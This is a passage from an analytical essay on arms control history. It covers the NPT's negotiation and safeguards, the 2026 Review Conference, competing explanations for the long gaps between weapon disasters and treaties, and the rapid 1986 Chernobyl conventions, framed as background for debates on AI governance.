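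The inspection article took longer. The American and Soviet negotiators presented identical drafts in August 1967 but left that article blank. West Germany, Italy and three smaller countries already had inspectors from Euratom, the atomic energy community they had formed with France. They did not want the IAEA to repeat the work, and some feared that foreign inspectors would steal commercial secrets. The Soviet Union replied that Euratom inspections would amount to allies inspecting one another.

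In January 1968 the two sides settled on a text that let countries reach an inspection agreement with the IAEA either separately or as a group. Euratom could keep its inspectors, but the IAEA had to be able to check their findings. Countries without the bomb also complained that only their industries would bear the burden of inspection. Johnson had answered this complaint in December 1967 by offering to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear plants, except those with a military purpose. Britain made a similar offer, but the Soviet Union did not.

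Other governments wanted more in return for giving up nuclear weapons. The joint American and Soviet drafts contained little about disarmament until Mexico and others proposed amendments. According to an American document in Burr (2018), *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, the duty to negotiate on disarmament came from a "fear" of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". The United States and the Soviet Union accepted Mexico's proposals on disarmament and peaceful uses because they needed the votes.

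These concessions did not satisfy everyone. According to the History News Network's *40th Anniversary of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, Italy still disliked its inferior status, Australia worried that its region might become more dangerous, and India bordered both China and Pakistan. India never signed. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to four, with 21 abstentions.

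### What each side gave up

| Article | Who it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| I | Countries with nuclear weapons | Never transfer the weapons to anyone or help a country without them to make them |
| II | Countries without nuclear weapons | Never receive, make or acquire them |
| III | Mainly countries without them | Accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| IV | All parties | Respect the right to peaceful nuclear energy and share technology where possible |
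| VI | All parties | Negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |

Article III also bars every party from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without the bomb unless safeguards will apply. This went far beyond the IAEA's powers in 1957.

The exchange was uneven because inspectors could check whether a country without the bomb was keeping its promise, but Article VI, on disarmament, had no deadline and no inspectors. Article IV allowed countries to enrich uranium and separate plutonium for civil purposes, which would bring them much closer to a bomb. A member could also withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. American officials warned during the negotiations that a country could legally reach what they called "nuclear pregnancy" and then leave.

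The parties originally agreed to the treaty for only 25 years, with a review conference every five. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

### From signature to India's test

The treaty could take effect only after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other countries ratified it. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the American vote until March 1969, and the treaty took effect in March 1970.

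In 1971 the IAEA approved a standard agreement for what became known as comprehensive safeguards. A government reports all the nuclear material it has, and inspectors compare its records with what they measure at particular points in its plants. They use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The aim is to notice in time if enough material for a bomb is missing, which the agency puts at about eight kilograms of plutonium.

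The inspectors worked almost entirely from what governments had declared, partly because West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries had insisted that routine inspections interfere as little as possible with their plants. These countries waited until the mid-1970s to ratify the treaty.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and called the explosion peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with American heavy water. India had not joined the NPT, and the IAEA had no safeguards on the reactor. Molotov had described this danger to Dulles twenty years earlier.

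After India's test, the CIA named ten countries that might follow. A few years before, it had expected only one. Countries that sold nuclear technology drew up a list of goods they would export only under safeguards, and the main suppliers began meeting to agree on common rules. Robichaud treats the test as a turning point for such controls, which governments could agree on much faster than a treaty because they were voluntary.

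### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted comprehensive safeguards. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Iraq was building with French help. Over the next decade Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium, partly with large electromagnets, a method the Americans had used in 1945 and then abandoned. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. They checked the fuel Iraq had declared there and found nothing missing.

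Inspectors uncovered the programme only because Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991. After the war, the UN Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere in Iraq. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of an inspection team that was photographing trucks carrying the magnets away. UN teams went on to destroy the programme's equipment.

The safeguards had worked as designed but still failed to find a weapons programme, much as the American consultants of 1946 had feared.

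In 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency could request special inspections of undeclared sites. The next year, North Korea refused one and threatened to leave the NPT after inspectors found that it had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. It left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

On 15 May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, almost six years after inspectors uncovered the Iraqi programme and nearly 52 years after Hiroshima. A country that accepts it must report much more, including uranium mines, relevant research and factories that make parts for enrichment equipment. Inspectors can usually visit on 24 hours' notice, and sometimes on two hours' notice. They can also take dust samples, which may reveal enrichment or plutonium work that a government has not reported.

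The IAEA could not impose the Additional Protocol on existing members of the NPT, because a new legal duty needed each country's consent. The protocol is in force in about 140 countries, according to Asterisk. Robichaud sees this history as a reason not to despair when the first rules are weak, since governments can strengthen them after a warning. They did, but the correction took decades, and the warnings were a nuclear explosion in India and a weapons programme in Iraq that inspectors found only after a war.

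France and China joined the NPT in 1992. China had long condemned the treaty as a superpower monopoly, while France had stayed out but promised to behave as if it belonged. Both joined as nuclear-weapon states, so neither had to give up any warheads. South Africa, by contrast, dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991 as a country without nuclear weapons.

### The forecasts and the treaty's share of the credit

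Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The count below includes Israel from 1967, when it secretly built its first bomb, and India from its test in 1974.

| Year | Kennedy's fear in 1963 | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |
| 2026 | No forecast | 9 |

Four of the eight countries on McNamara's list eventually built the bomb: China, Israel, India and South Africa. Only China and Israel did so within his ten years. The forecasts were therefore much too high in total, and they also missed Pakistan and North Korea, which later built it too.

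The NPT may not explain the difference, because the countries that joined were often those that had little wish for a bomb. American intelligence already thought Japan and West Germany unlikely to build one in 1964, four years before the treaty opened. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out, while Iraq and North Korea joined and broke the rules. Many other members had an American or Soviet guarantee of protection, and Washington and Moscow put pressure on allies that showed interest in nuclear weapons. The original forecasts may also have been wrong, since they gave too much weight to what countries could build and too little to what they wanted.

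The treaty probably still made some difference. Countries already willing to forgo the bomb were more likely to join, but the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in a 2016 study and still found that members were less likely to pursue the bomb. The NPT also gave each government some assurance about its neighbours and gave other countries a legal reason to object when a member cheated. Robichaud thinks that the guarantees, controls and threats of punishment reinforced one another, and that a general norm against getting the bomb may have mattered more than any of them. If he is right, it may be impossible to separate the treaty's effect from the others.

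The NPT did far less to reduce existing arsenals. More than 12,000 warheads remained in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to SIPRI figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The last treaty limiting those two arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The NPT's 191 parties met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts, each meant to be acceptable to more governments than the one before, but never put the last one to the conference. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed during drafting, including calls for a successor to New START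 and a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

The immediate dispute was over Iran. The United States and Israel had gone to war with it on 28 February. By the end, only one paragraph about Iran's nuclear programme remained in the draft. It said that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and the parties could not agree on that either. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. Iran's delegate replied that two countries with nuclear weapons had attacked one without them.

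Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the failure to this single regional issue. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers, which were unwilling to discuss disarmament seriously. The last draft failed because of the Iran paragraph, but the nuclear powers' reluctance helps explain why the draft had so little left in it.

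Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the treaty's obligations remained in force, but she warned the nuclear powers that if they neglected their own promises, they should not assume others would keep theirs. The same divisions remained six months later, according to Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026). The next review is due in 2031.

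## Why the delays were so long

For most of the time between each demonstration and its treaty, governments were not seriously negotiating that treaty. The table splits each delay, measured to the treaty's entry into force, into four parts. Figures are in years, and one row adds up to 0.1 less than the full delay because of rounding.

| Agreement | No serious talks on it | Talks that failed | Talks that produced it | Signature to entry into force | Total |
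|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 12.8 |
| CWC | 56.9 | 8.0 | 12.8 | 4.3 | 82.0 |
| IAEA Statute | 4.5 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 12.0 |
| NPT | 16.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 24.6 |

The split depends on which events count as the start of talks. For the Geneva Protocol, the failed talks are the Washington conference of 1921–22 and the successful ones are the six weeks in Geneva in 1925. For the CWC, the failed talks run from the Soviet draft of March 1972 to March 1980, when the working group that eventually produced the convention started. For both nuclear agreements, the failed talks are the UN talks of 1946 to 1949. The successful talks on the IAEA begin with Eisenhower's speech of December 1953, and those on the NPT begin with the first American draft, in August 1965.

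"Talks" here excludes speeches and appeals that led to no bargaining. It also excludes general disarmament conferences, including the League of Nations conference of 1932–34, which discussed gas among many other subjects and agreed on nothing.

The NPT row is the most open to dispute. If its negotiation began with Frank Aiken's proposal of October 1958, the time without talks falls from 16.2 years to 9.4 and the negotiation lengthens to 9.7 years. The CWC row is less open to dispute because even if talks began in 1968, when chemical weapons returned to the agenda in Geneva, 53 years had already passed since Ypres.

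On the table's dates, the period without talks makes up 77 per cent of the Geneva Protocol's lag, 69 per cent of the CWC's and 66 per cent of the NPT's. The First World War accounts for about three and a half years of the Protocol's period without talks. For the IAEA, however, the years without talks only slightly outnumber the years of failed talks. The wait after signature is never much more than a fifth of the total lag.

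Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, observes that discussions of arms control tend to focus on how states can prove their compliance without helping spies. He starts instead with why adversaries negotiate at all. For three of these four agreements, most of the delay was in getting adversaries to negotiate.

### States keep weapons they find useful

The simplest explanation is that governments give up only the weapons they can do without. M. W. Royse argued in a 1928 book on aerial bombing that the more effective a weapon is, the less likely the laws of war are to restrict it. Richard Price, a political scientist who wrote a history of the taboo on gas, thinks the delegates of 1899 found gas shells easy to ban partly because they assumed armies did not need them. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, ridicules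 the belief that hostile governments will limit weapons they consider critical to their political goals (NIPP 2026).

If this is right, bans should come early for weapons that generals dismiss, and late or never for weapons they prize. Biological and nuclear weapons fit this pattern well. Nixon's advisers saw little military use for biological weapons, and a ban on possessing them followed within three years. No country with nuclear weapons has accepted a ban on possessing them.

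Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, uses the same idea to explain inspections. Some powerful countries thought chemical and biological weapons less effective than their other weapons, so cheating by others mattered less to them. He adds that the chemical treaty got inspectors and the biological one did not because armies expected gas to be more effective in battle than biological weapons.

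A weapon's military usefulness is a much worse explanation of when it was banned. Armies used about 65,000 tons of gas in a single year, so they clearly thought it was worth having, yet the Geneva Protocol banned its use only seven years later. The Protocol arguably restricted states little, since they kept their stocks and many kept the right to retaliate. That explains well why the ban was weak, but not why it came ten years after Ypres.

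The later history of gas is even harder to square with the idea that states ban weapons they can do without. British military chiefs advised against using gas in 1944, and within a few years the strongest powers also had nuclear weapons. If gas had become dispensable, a ban on owning it should have been possible in the 1950s. Instead, the United States and the Soviet Union went on to hold roughly 70,000 tonnes between them.

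This explanation also risks being circular if the only evidence of a weapon's usefulness is whether states stockpiled it or gave it up by treaty. Testing it requires evidence of what officials thought before they decided, such as the advice Nixon received in 1969. Price does not think military value alone can explain the taboo on gas.

### Inspectors who see enough may see too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) examines why governments so often refuse to let in weapons inspectors. Weapons are expensive, and two rivals who both arm may end up roughly where they began, so both should prefer an agreement that saves the money. The usual explanation for why they don't reach one is that each fears the other will cheat, but a government can address that fear by allowing inspections.

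The model has two states, A and B, that repeatedly divide something they both want. In each period B can spend *k* on trying to arm, and the attempt succeeds with probability *λ*. A detects a failed attempt with probability *τ*. A can respond to B's arming, or to the fear of it, with war, sanctions or a build-up of its own. Under a deal, B does not arm and A gives it a better share.

Suppose first that A relies on spies and satellites. A deal can work only if

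*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *P*) − *k*

Here *δ* is the weight the states give to the next period compared with this one. *S* is what the deal saves the two states together by avoiding arms and conflict, which is also the most A can offer B as a reward. *W* is what B could expect from a conflict once it had armed, and *P* is what it would get if A caught and punished it. The left side is the reward B puts at risk by cheating, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost.

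When *τ* is too low to satisfy this condition, B can raise it by admitting inspectors. But the inspectors may also learn where B's forces are weak, which improves A's prospects in a war. The second condition is therefore that what A would gain by attacking with this information, plus what B would gain by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm, must not exceed the total the two states have to share. Otherwise, no division will satisfy both.

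The two conditions set a minimum and a maximum level of inspection. Suppose A needs inspections that would catch cheating at least six times in ten, but B is safe only with inspections that would catch it at most four times in ten. No level of inspection suits both, so they make no deal, even though both would be better off with one.

A more surprising result is that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing of military value, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough monitoring, A would notice as soon as B began arming and could respond at least as well as it could have without a deal.

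The conflict between transparency and security is worse for some weapons and states than for others. Small weapons that look like civilian goods require more searching, which is more dangerous for a secretive government or where the sites hold other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare making nuclear material with turning it into a bomb. Reactors and enrichment plants are usually large and few, but a team could assemble a bomb at any one of many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit all of them to enforce a ban on assembly.

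The theory has been tested on three periods that account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build in the open, so newspapers and spies were enough to check the limits. Checking armies would have required inspectors, and British ministers feared that inspectors would discover how poorly armed Britain was. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke in 1933 of "the bareness of the cupboard". If France found out, it might stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

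Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both hid the programmes and guarded him. He had reason to fear the inspectors, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was still hiding something, and the United States invaded in 2003.

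During the Cold War, the superpowers agreed to limit long-range missiles once satellites could count the silos. Verifying the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which covered mobile missiles, required inspectors. Both sides accepted inspections after the Americans narrowed their demand to one factory and devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

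Coe and Vaynman did not test the theory on any of the four agreements in the table, but it fits much of their history. Governments first agreed to ban the use of gas, and breaches of that ban can be detected without inspectors. The Soviet Union refused inspectors in its uranium mines in 1946 and in its chemical plants in the 1970s. In 1984 the United States demanded access to any chemical site, although its intelligence agencies, Joint Chiefs and State Department objected to opening sensitive American sites. It retreated from the demand in 1991. Under the IAEA and the NPT, inspectors were placed mainly in civilian plants, where they would find fewer military secrets.

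The Biological Weapons Convention fits this theory poorly. Germ laboratories are small and look civilian, so the treaty should have needed very intrusive inspections or failed, but it passed without any. A defender of the theory could say that governments thought nobody would be tempted to cheat, although the Soviet Union did cheat. That defense relies on the weapons seeming to be of little use, so it is an argument about usefulness.

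The theory also has trouble explaining the timing. Soviet leaders accepted chemical inspections in August 1987, though what an inspector could learn at a chemical plant hadn't changed much. Coe and Vaynman found that in the missile talks the same leaders had decided that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence. A similar change of mind probably helped the chemical talks. But if a new leader can decide that inspections are safe, the theory must also explain why such leaders appear when they do.

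The conflict between transparency and security therefore best explains why some talks failed or dragged on. The CWC, which has the most demanding inspections of the four agreements, also took by far the longest to negotiate. The conflict is a weaker explanation for the decades when nobody was negotiating. Governments may have avoided talks because they expected them to fail over inspections, but there is little sign that they were thinking about inspections for gas at all between the mid-1930s and the late 1960s.

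### How common inspection is

If inspection is as dangerous to accept as this theory implies, most arms agreements should lack it. The best recent evidence comes from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. Its *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of arms control agreements since 1817. In April 2026, about sixty researchers and students spent two days working with the database, and several teams published their results.

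Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements dating from 1817 to 2021 into four groups by strength of oversight. Agreements in the strictest group give an independent body the right to check what states report. Those in the second rely on states to report on themselves, and those in the third only let states raise concerns with one another. The fourth and largest group, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, has no oversight. The team counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

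The 40 per cent without oversight is a share of agreements, not of regulated weapons as the article's heading says, and a minor regional pact counts as much as the NPT. The title mentions 80 years, but the data cover about 200, including a long period when international inspection hardly existed. The share without oversight among agreements made since 1945 could well be lower.

Some of the grouping is also doubtful. The article names the SALT agreements, which limited long-range missiles, among its examples of independent inspection, but Coe and Vaynman class SALT I as a deal that each side monitored by satellite. American and Soviet inspectors, rather than an independent body, checked compliance with the INF Treaty. The article does not show how the team classified each agreement, so readers cannot check the figure of 17.

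The zero for the 2000s looks wrong by the article's own definition. In 2006 five Central Asian countries signed a treaty making their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone and requiring each of them to accept IAEA safeguards and the Additional Protocol. The team may have left it out because it uses an existing inspectorate rather than creating one. The general pattern of many verified agreements around the end of the Cold War and few since is still believable and does not depend on the exact counts.

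Wan and colleagues attribute the good years for arms control to mutual trust at a time when both sides felt vulnerable. Trust is an odd explanation, since states ask for inspectors mainly when they don't trust each other. Coe and Vaynman argue that good monitoring makes trust unnecessary, and the Cold War treaties seem to support them.

A different team asked whether more dangerous weapons get stricter checks. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using features such as how many methods of checking each one has and how far inspectors may go. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than the rest, but the highest scores went to treaties between two rivals of similar strength:

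| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I, on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.7 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |

The team concludes that the politics of a negotiation explains the exceptions better than the danger of the weapon does. That is plausible, but the scores are rough. The team chose the weights itself and does not explain how it picked the 31 agreements. It ranks the Antarctic Treaty, under which the main parties may inspect any station at any time, below the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

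### Waiting until the leading powers want to limit others

Another explanation is that treaties come when the strongest states find a common interest in keeping a weapon from everyone else. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that Washington and Moscow used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because both feared that such challenges could lead to war between them. Trager argues more generally that arms control rarely limits the power of strong states, but that a few states allowed to keep a weapon have a good reason to stop others from getting it.

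The NPT fits this explanation better than any other agreement. It let five countries keep their weapons, and two of those five wrote most of it. That bargain wasn't possible in 1946, when the Soviet Union was one of the countries the Americans wanted to keep from getting the bomb. The United States presented its draft of the NPT ten months after China's first nuclear test.

The fastest legal limit on gas came in June 1919, when the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have chemical weapons. That was four years and two months after Ypres and almost six years before the Geneva Protocol. The victors could agree on it quickly because it disarmed Germany rather than themselves.

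But it was not enough for both powers to have the bomb. Their common interest in a treaty also had to outweigh their disputes. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and sixteen years passed before it and the United States exchanged drafts of the NPT. For much of that time, their dispute over NATO's nuclear sharing and West Germany mattered more to both.

The CWC is the clearest case against this explanation. A treaty designed to protect the strong would have let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their gas while denying it to Iraq. The Americans did ask to keep a small reserve, but they dropped that demand in 1991, and the two largest owners agreed to destroy all their stocks. They may have agreed because they had better weapons and poorer countries did not. If so, the explanation works only when we also consider how useful the weapon is, because strong states will give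 up a weapon they hardly need in order to take it away from others.

Governments also seldom have a single motive. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims of treaties: to disarm, to make relations between rivals more stable, and to gain an advantage. He finds that policymakers have usually pursued several at once. The NPT's opponents could call it a privilege for five states while its supporters believed it made nuclear war less likely.

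### Ratification and industry at home

An older group of scholars thought domestic politics was the most important obstacle to arms control. Their best example is the Geneva Protocol. One army department and the chemical industry helped keep the United States out of it for almost fifty years. Longer delays also make it more likely that a new government will have lost interest in a treaty.

Slow ratification does not seem to have been the main cause of the delays. The wait after signature is the shortest part of the lag for the CWC, the IAEA and the NPT, and for the Geneva Protocol it is 2.6 years out of nearly 13. The US Senate's refusal to ratify the Protocol delayed American membership and weakened the ban, but it added nothing to the lag in the table because the Protocol took effect in 1928 without the United States.

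*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026), another product of the Uppsala event, looked at states that sign treaties but do not ratify them. Treaties with more verification methods did not have significantly more missing ratifications, and if anything had slightly fewer. The team suspects that domestic politics explains why states fail to ratify, but bases this on earlier research and individual cases because its data do not measure domestic politics. Counting methods is also a crude way to judge how intrusive a treaty is, since one surprise visit to a weapons factory may worry a government more than five kinds of annual report.

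A better version of the argument is that domestic opponents have most of their influence before anyone signs, so counting unratified treaties understates it. Negotiators leave out whatever they expect a parliament or an industry to reject. Governments kept the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a political deal partly to avoid a vote in the Senate. West Germany and Japan got lighter nuclear inspections for their industries, and American fears for companies' secrets helped to stop inspections for biological weapons.

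Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic quarrels are mostly a symptom of limits on inspection. They argue that hawks object to a treaty because it allows too little inspection to catch cheats, and that it allows so little because the other side considers more unsafe. This explains American debates about Soviet missiles well, but it is a poor explanation of the Senate debate in 1926, when the Chemical Warfare Service was fighting for its own survival and the treaty had no inspections for anyone to fear.

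### Why nobody was negotiating about gas

None of these explanations accounts well for the longest gap in either history, the four decades after 1928 when governments made almost no serious effort to ban the possession of gas. Part of the reason may be that the Geneva Protocol already banned its use, and governments backed that ban with stockpiles for retaliation. This arrangement appeared to work in Europe during the Second World War. It did not protect the victims in Ethiopia, China and Yemen, who could not retaliate and had little influence over what the great powers negotiated.

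After 1945, governments working on disarmament focused mostly on the atomic bomb. They returned to chemical weapons only in the late 1960s, once the test ban and the NPT were finished or nearly so. It is hard to prove that the early ban delayed the later one, because nobody knows what governments would have done without the early ban. Something similar happened with nuclear testing, though, where a partial ban reduced fallout and with it the public pressure for a full ban.

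### Did Ypres and Hiroshima cause the treaties?

The argument that the disasters helped cause the treaties is that people can no longer dismiss a weapon's danger as hypothetical once it has been used. Captain Mahan had dismissed the danger of gas this way in 1899, but nobody could after Ypres. Hiroshima had an even more direct effect. It led within six months to the UN's atomic energy commission, and some of the commission's ideas went into the IAEA.

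Governments had already banned gas shells sixteen years before Ypres. In 1925 they banned germ warfare along with gas, although no germ attack had shocked the world as Ypres had. So a ban did not require a disaster first, though the memory of gas had helped to produce the 1925 text, to which Poland added germ warfare.

Both attacks also persuaded rivals to get the weapon. British troops used chlorine five months after Ypres, almost ten years before states signed the Protocol. Stalin began his crash programme in August 1945, and the Soviet Union had a bomb four years later, eight years before the IAEA existed. These races would probably have happened anyway, because chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical and the Soviet government knew about the American project before Hiroshima. But the attacks made the races more urgent, and the resulting stockpiles made later agreements harder to verify.

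Most of the treaties followed a later shock more closely than they followed Ypres or Hiroshima. Eisenhower proposed the IAEA less than four months after the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used fusion, and the CWC opened for signature less than five years after Halabja. This timing is weak evidence that the later shocks led to the treaties. Between Hiroshima and the opening of the NPT, at least six events could be called shocks: the first Soviet test, the first hydrogen explosion, the Soviet fusion test, Castle Bravo, the Cuban crisis and the Chinese test. With one every few years, almost any treaty would have followed one closely.

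Looking at what officials did differently after each event is more informative. Johnson set up a committee on the spread of nuclear weapons within weeks of the Chinese test, which is good evidence that the test mattered. The evidence for Halabja is mixed, because the attack made the talks more urgent but came seven months after the Soviet Union gave up its main objection. For Ypres, the League's decision in 1920 to keep working on gas reflected fear of air attacks as well as the memory of the war.

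Ypres and Hiroshima probably did most to determine which weapons governments tried to control, but they had much less influence on when binding treaties followed. The timing depended on events that nobody could have predicted in 1915 or 1945. For example, delegates at a conference on the arms trade needed something to agree on, and a Soviet leader decided that foreign inspectors were less dangerous than his generals claimed.

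## Treaties that came within months, or before any disaster

Ypres and Hiroshima come up in arguments about AI because each was a disaster that was eventually followed by a treaty. Because they were chosen this way, the two cases can show how long the treaties took, but not how often disasters lead to treaties or whether governments need a disaster before they will sign one. To answer those questions, we also need to look at disasters that weren't followed by a treaty and treaties signed before any disaster.

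The delays have the same problem. A delay can be measured only once a treaty exists, so an average of known delays leaves out every disaster that never led to a treaty and makes governments look faster than they are.

The table sorts cases into four groups. Lags run to adoption or signature, in completed years and months.

| Group | Case | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster, binding treaty | Sinking of the *Titanic*, 1912 | Convention on safety at sea, 1914 (1 year 9 months) |
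| | Ypres, 1915 | Geneva Protocol, 1925 (10 years 1 month) |
| | Hiroshima, 1945 | NPT, 1968 (22 years 10 months) |
| | Chernobyl, 1986 | Two nuclear accident conventions, 1986 (5 months) |
| | SARS, 2003 | Revised International Health Regulations, 2005 (2 years 2 months) |
| Disaster, no binding treaty | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Voluntary standards and reviews |
| | Fukushima, 2011 | Non-binding action plan |
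| | Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | Calls for better coordination |
| | COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic agreement adopted in 2025, not yet open for signature |
| No disaster, binding treaty | Explosive bullets | St Petersburg Declaration, 1868 |
| | Bombing from balloons | Hague declaration, 1899 |
| | Antarctica | Antarctic Treaty, 1959 |
| | Nuclear weapons in orbit | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 |
| | Blinding lasers | Protocol to a UN weapons convention, 1995 |
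| No disaster, no binding treaty | Conventional weapons in orbit | UN discussions since the 1980s |
| | Autonomous weapons | UN talks since 2014 |

These rows are examples, so the number in each group is not a success rate. The last group is probably the largest, and it is the hardest to count because few people write histories of treaties that were never signed. It includes the effort to regulate autonomous weapons. In November 2026 governments agreed to two more years of talks on these weapons without committing to binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

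### Chernobyl

Early on 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps running as it slowed down. The reactor surged out of control and exploded. It burned for about ten days, and the wind carried radioactive material across much of Europe. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people from the surrounding area.

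The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident. On 28 April 1986, workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, found radiation that had not come from their own reactors. Moscow admitted the accident that evening, after Sweden pressed for an explanation. No general treaty had required the Soviet Union to report the accident sooner.

On 14 May 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev proposed on television that countries set up a system of prompt warning through the IAEA. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that the agency's board decided a week later to convene government experts to draft two agreements, one on notification and one on assistance. The experts did most of the work in four weeks that July and August. A special session of the agency's General Conference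 adopted both texts on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion.

The rules for entry into force were also unusually easy to meet. Each convention needed the consent of only three states, which they could give simply by signing. Three did so for the notification convention on the first day, and it took effect on 27 October (IAEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). The other convention followed on 26 February 1987 (Wikipedia, *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*). Several governments said when they signed that they were willing to apply the conventions at once (IAEA, *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions*, 1986). The CWC took more than four years to enter into force.

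### What the 1986 conventions required

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (text published by the Centre for International Law, 2019) requires a government to report an accident if radioactive material has crossed, or may cross, an international border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The government must "forthwith notify" the countries at risk and the IAEA of the accident's time, place and nature. It must then share any information it has that could help others protect themselves, such as the likely cause, the amount and chemical form of the release, and the weather forecast.

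The duty covers every nuclear reactor "wherever located", but not nuclear weapons. States may choose to report other accidents, and the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report those involving weapons. A state can also refuse to let an arbitrator or the International Court of Justice settle its disputes under the convention.

The second convention sets out how a country can ask for help after an accident and who directs the helpers. A government that receives a request must reply promptly but can refuse.

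Neither convention regulates how reactors are built or run. Governments gave up only the freedom to keep quiet about accidents that their neighbours could detect anyway. The first worldwide treaty on the safety of nuclear plants, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, came in June 1994, more than eight years after Chernobyl, and took effect in October 1996. Even it sets mostly general duties and relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. The five-month delay therefore applies only to the easier part of the response. The notification convention has nevertheless lasted, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, including a few international organisations.

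### Why the IAEA made a difference

The negotiators had existing guidelines to work from. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in January 1984 and on reporting accidents and exchanging information in January 1985, according to a footnote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986). These covered much the same ground as the two conventions, and the assistance convention's preamble mentions the agency's work on guidelines. Saying that the law took five months is therefore a little misleading, because experts had been working out its substance for years and lacked only governments willing to be bound.

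The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, gives the best-developed account of the agency's role. It argues that the conventions would probably have taken years without the IAEA. The Soviet Union was already a member, so it could attend without accepting a Western invitation, and the agency employed both nuclear engineers and people who could draft treaties. The obvious alternatives were worse because any permanent member could block the Security Council, the UN's disaster-relief office had little to do with reactors, and the OECD, whose members were mostly Western economies, excluded the Soviet Union.

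This argument is persuasive, but the supporting comparisons are loose. The law of the sea, which took nine years to negotiate, covers subjects from fishing to seabed mining, while the Chernobyl conventions covered only notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and providing assistance. Gorbachev's speech also matters because it shows that, within three weeks of the disaster, the government that had caused it was asking for a treaty. An agency cannot supply that political support.

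### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Seven years before Chernobyl, on 28 March 1979, a cooling failure and operator errors partly melted a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, and nobody died at the time. But officials contradicted one another, a film about a nuclear cover-up had opened twelve days earlier, and about 140,000 people left the area.

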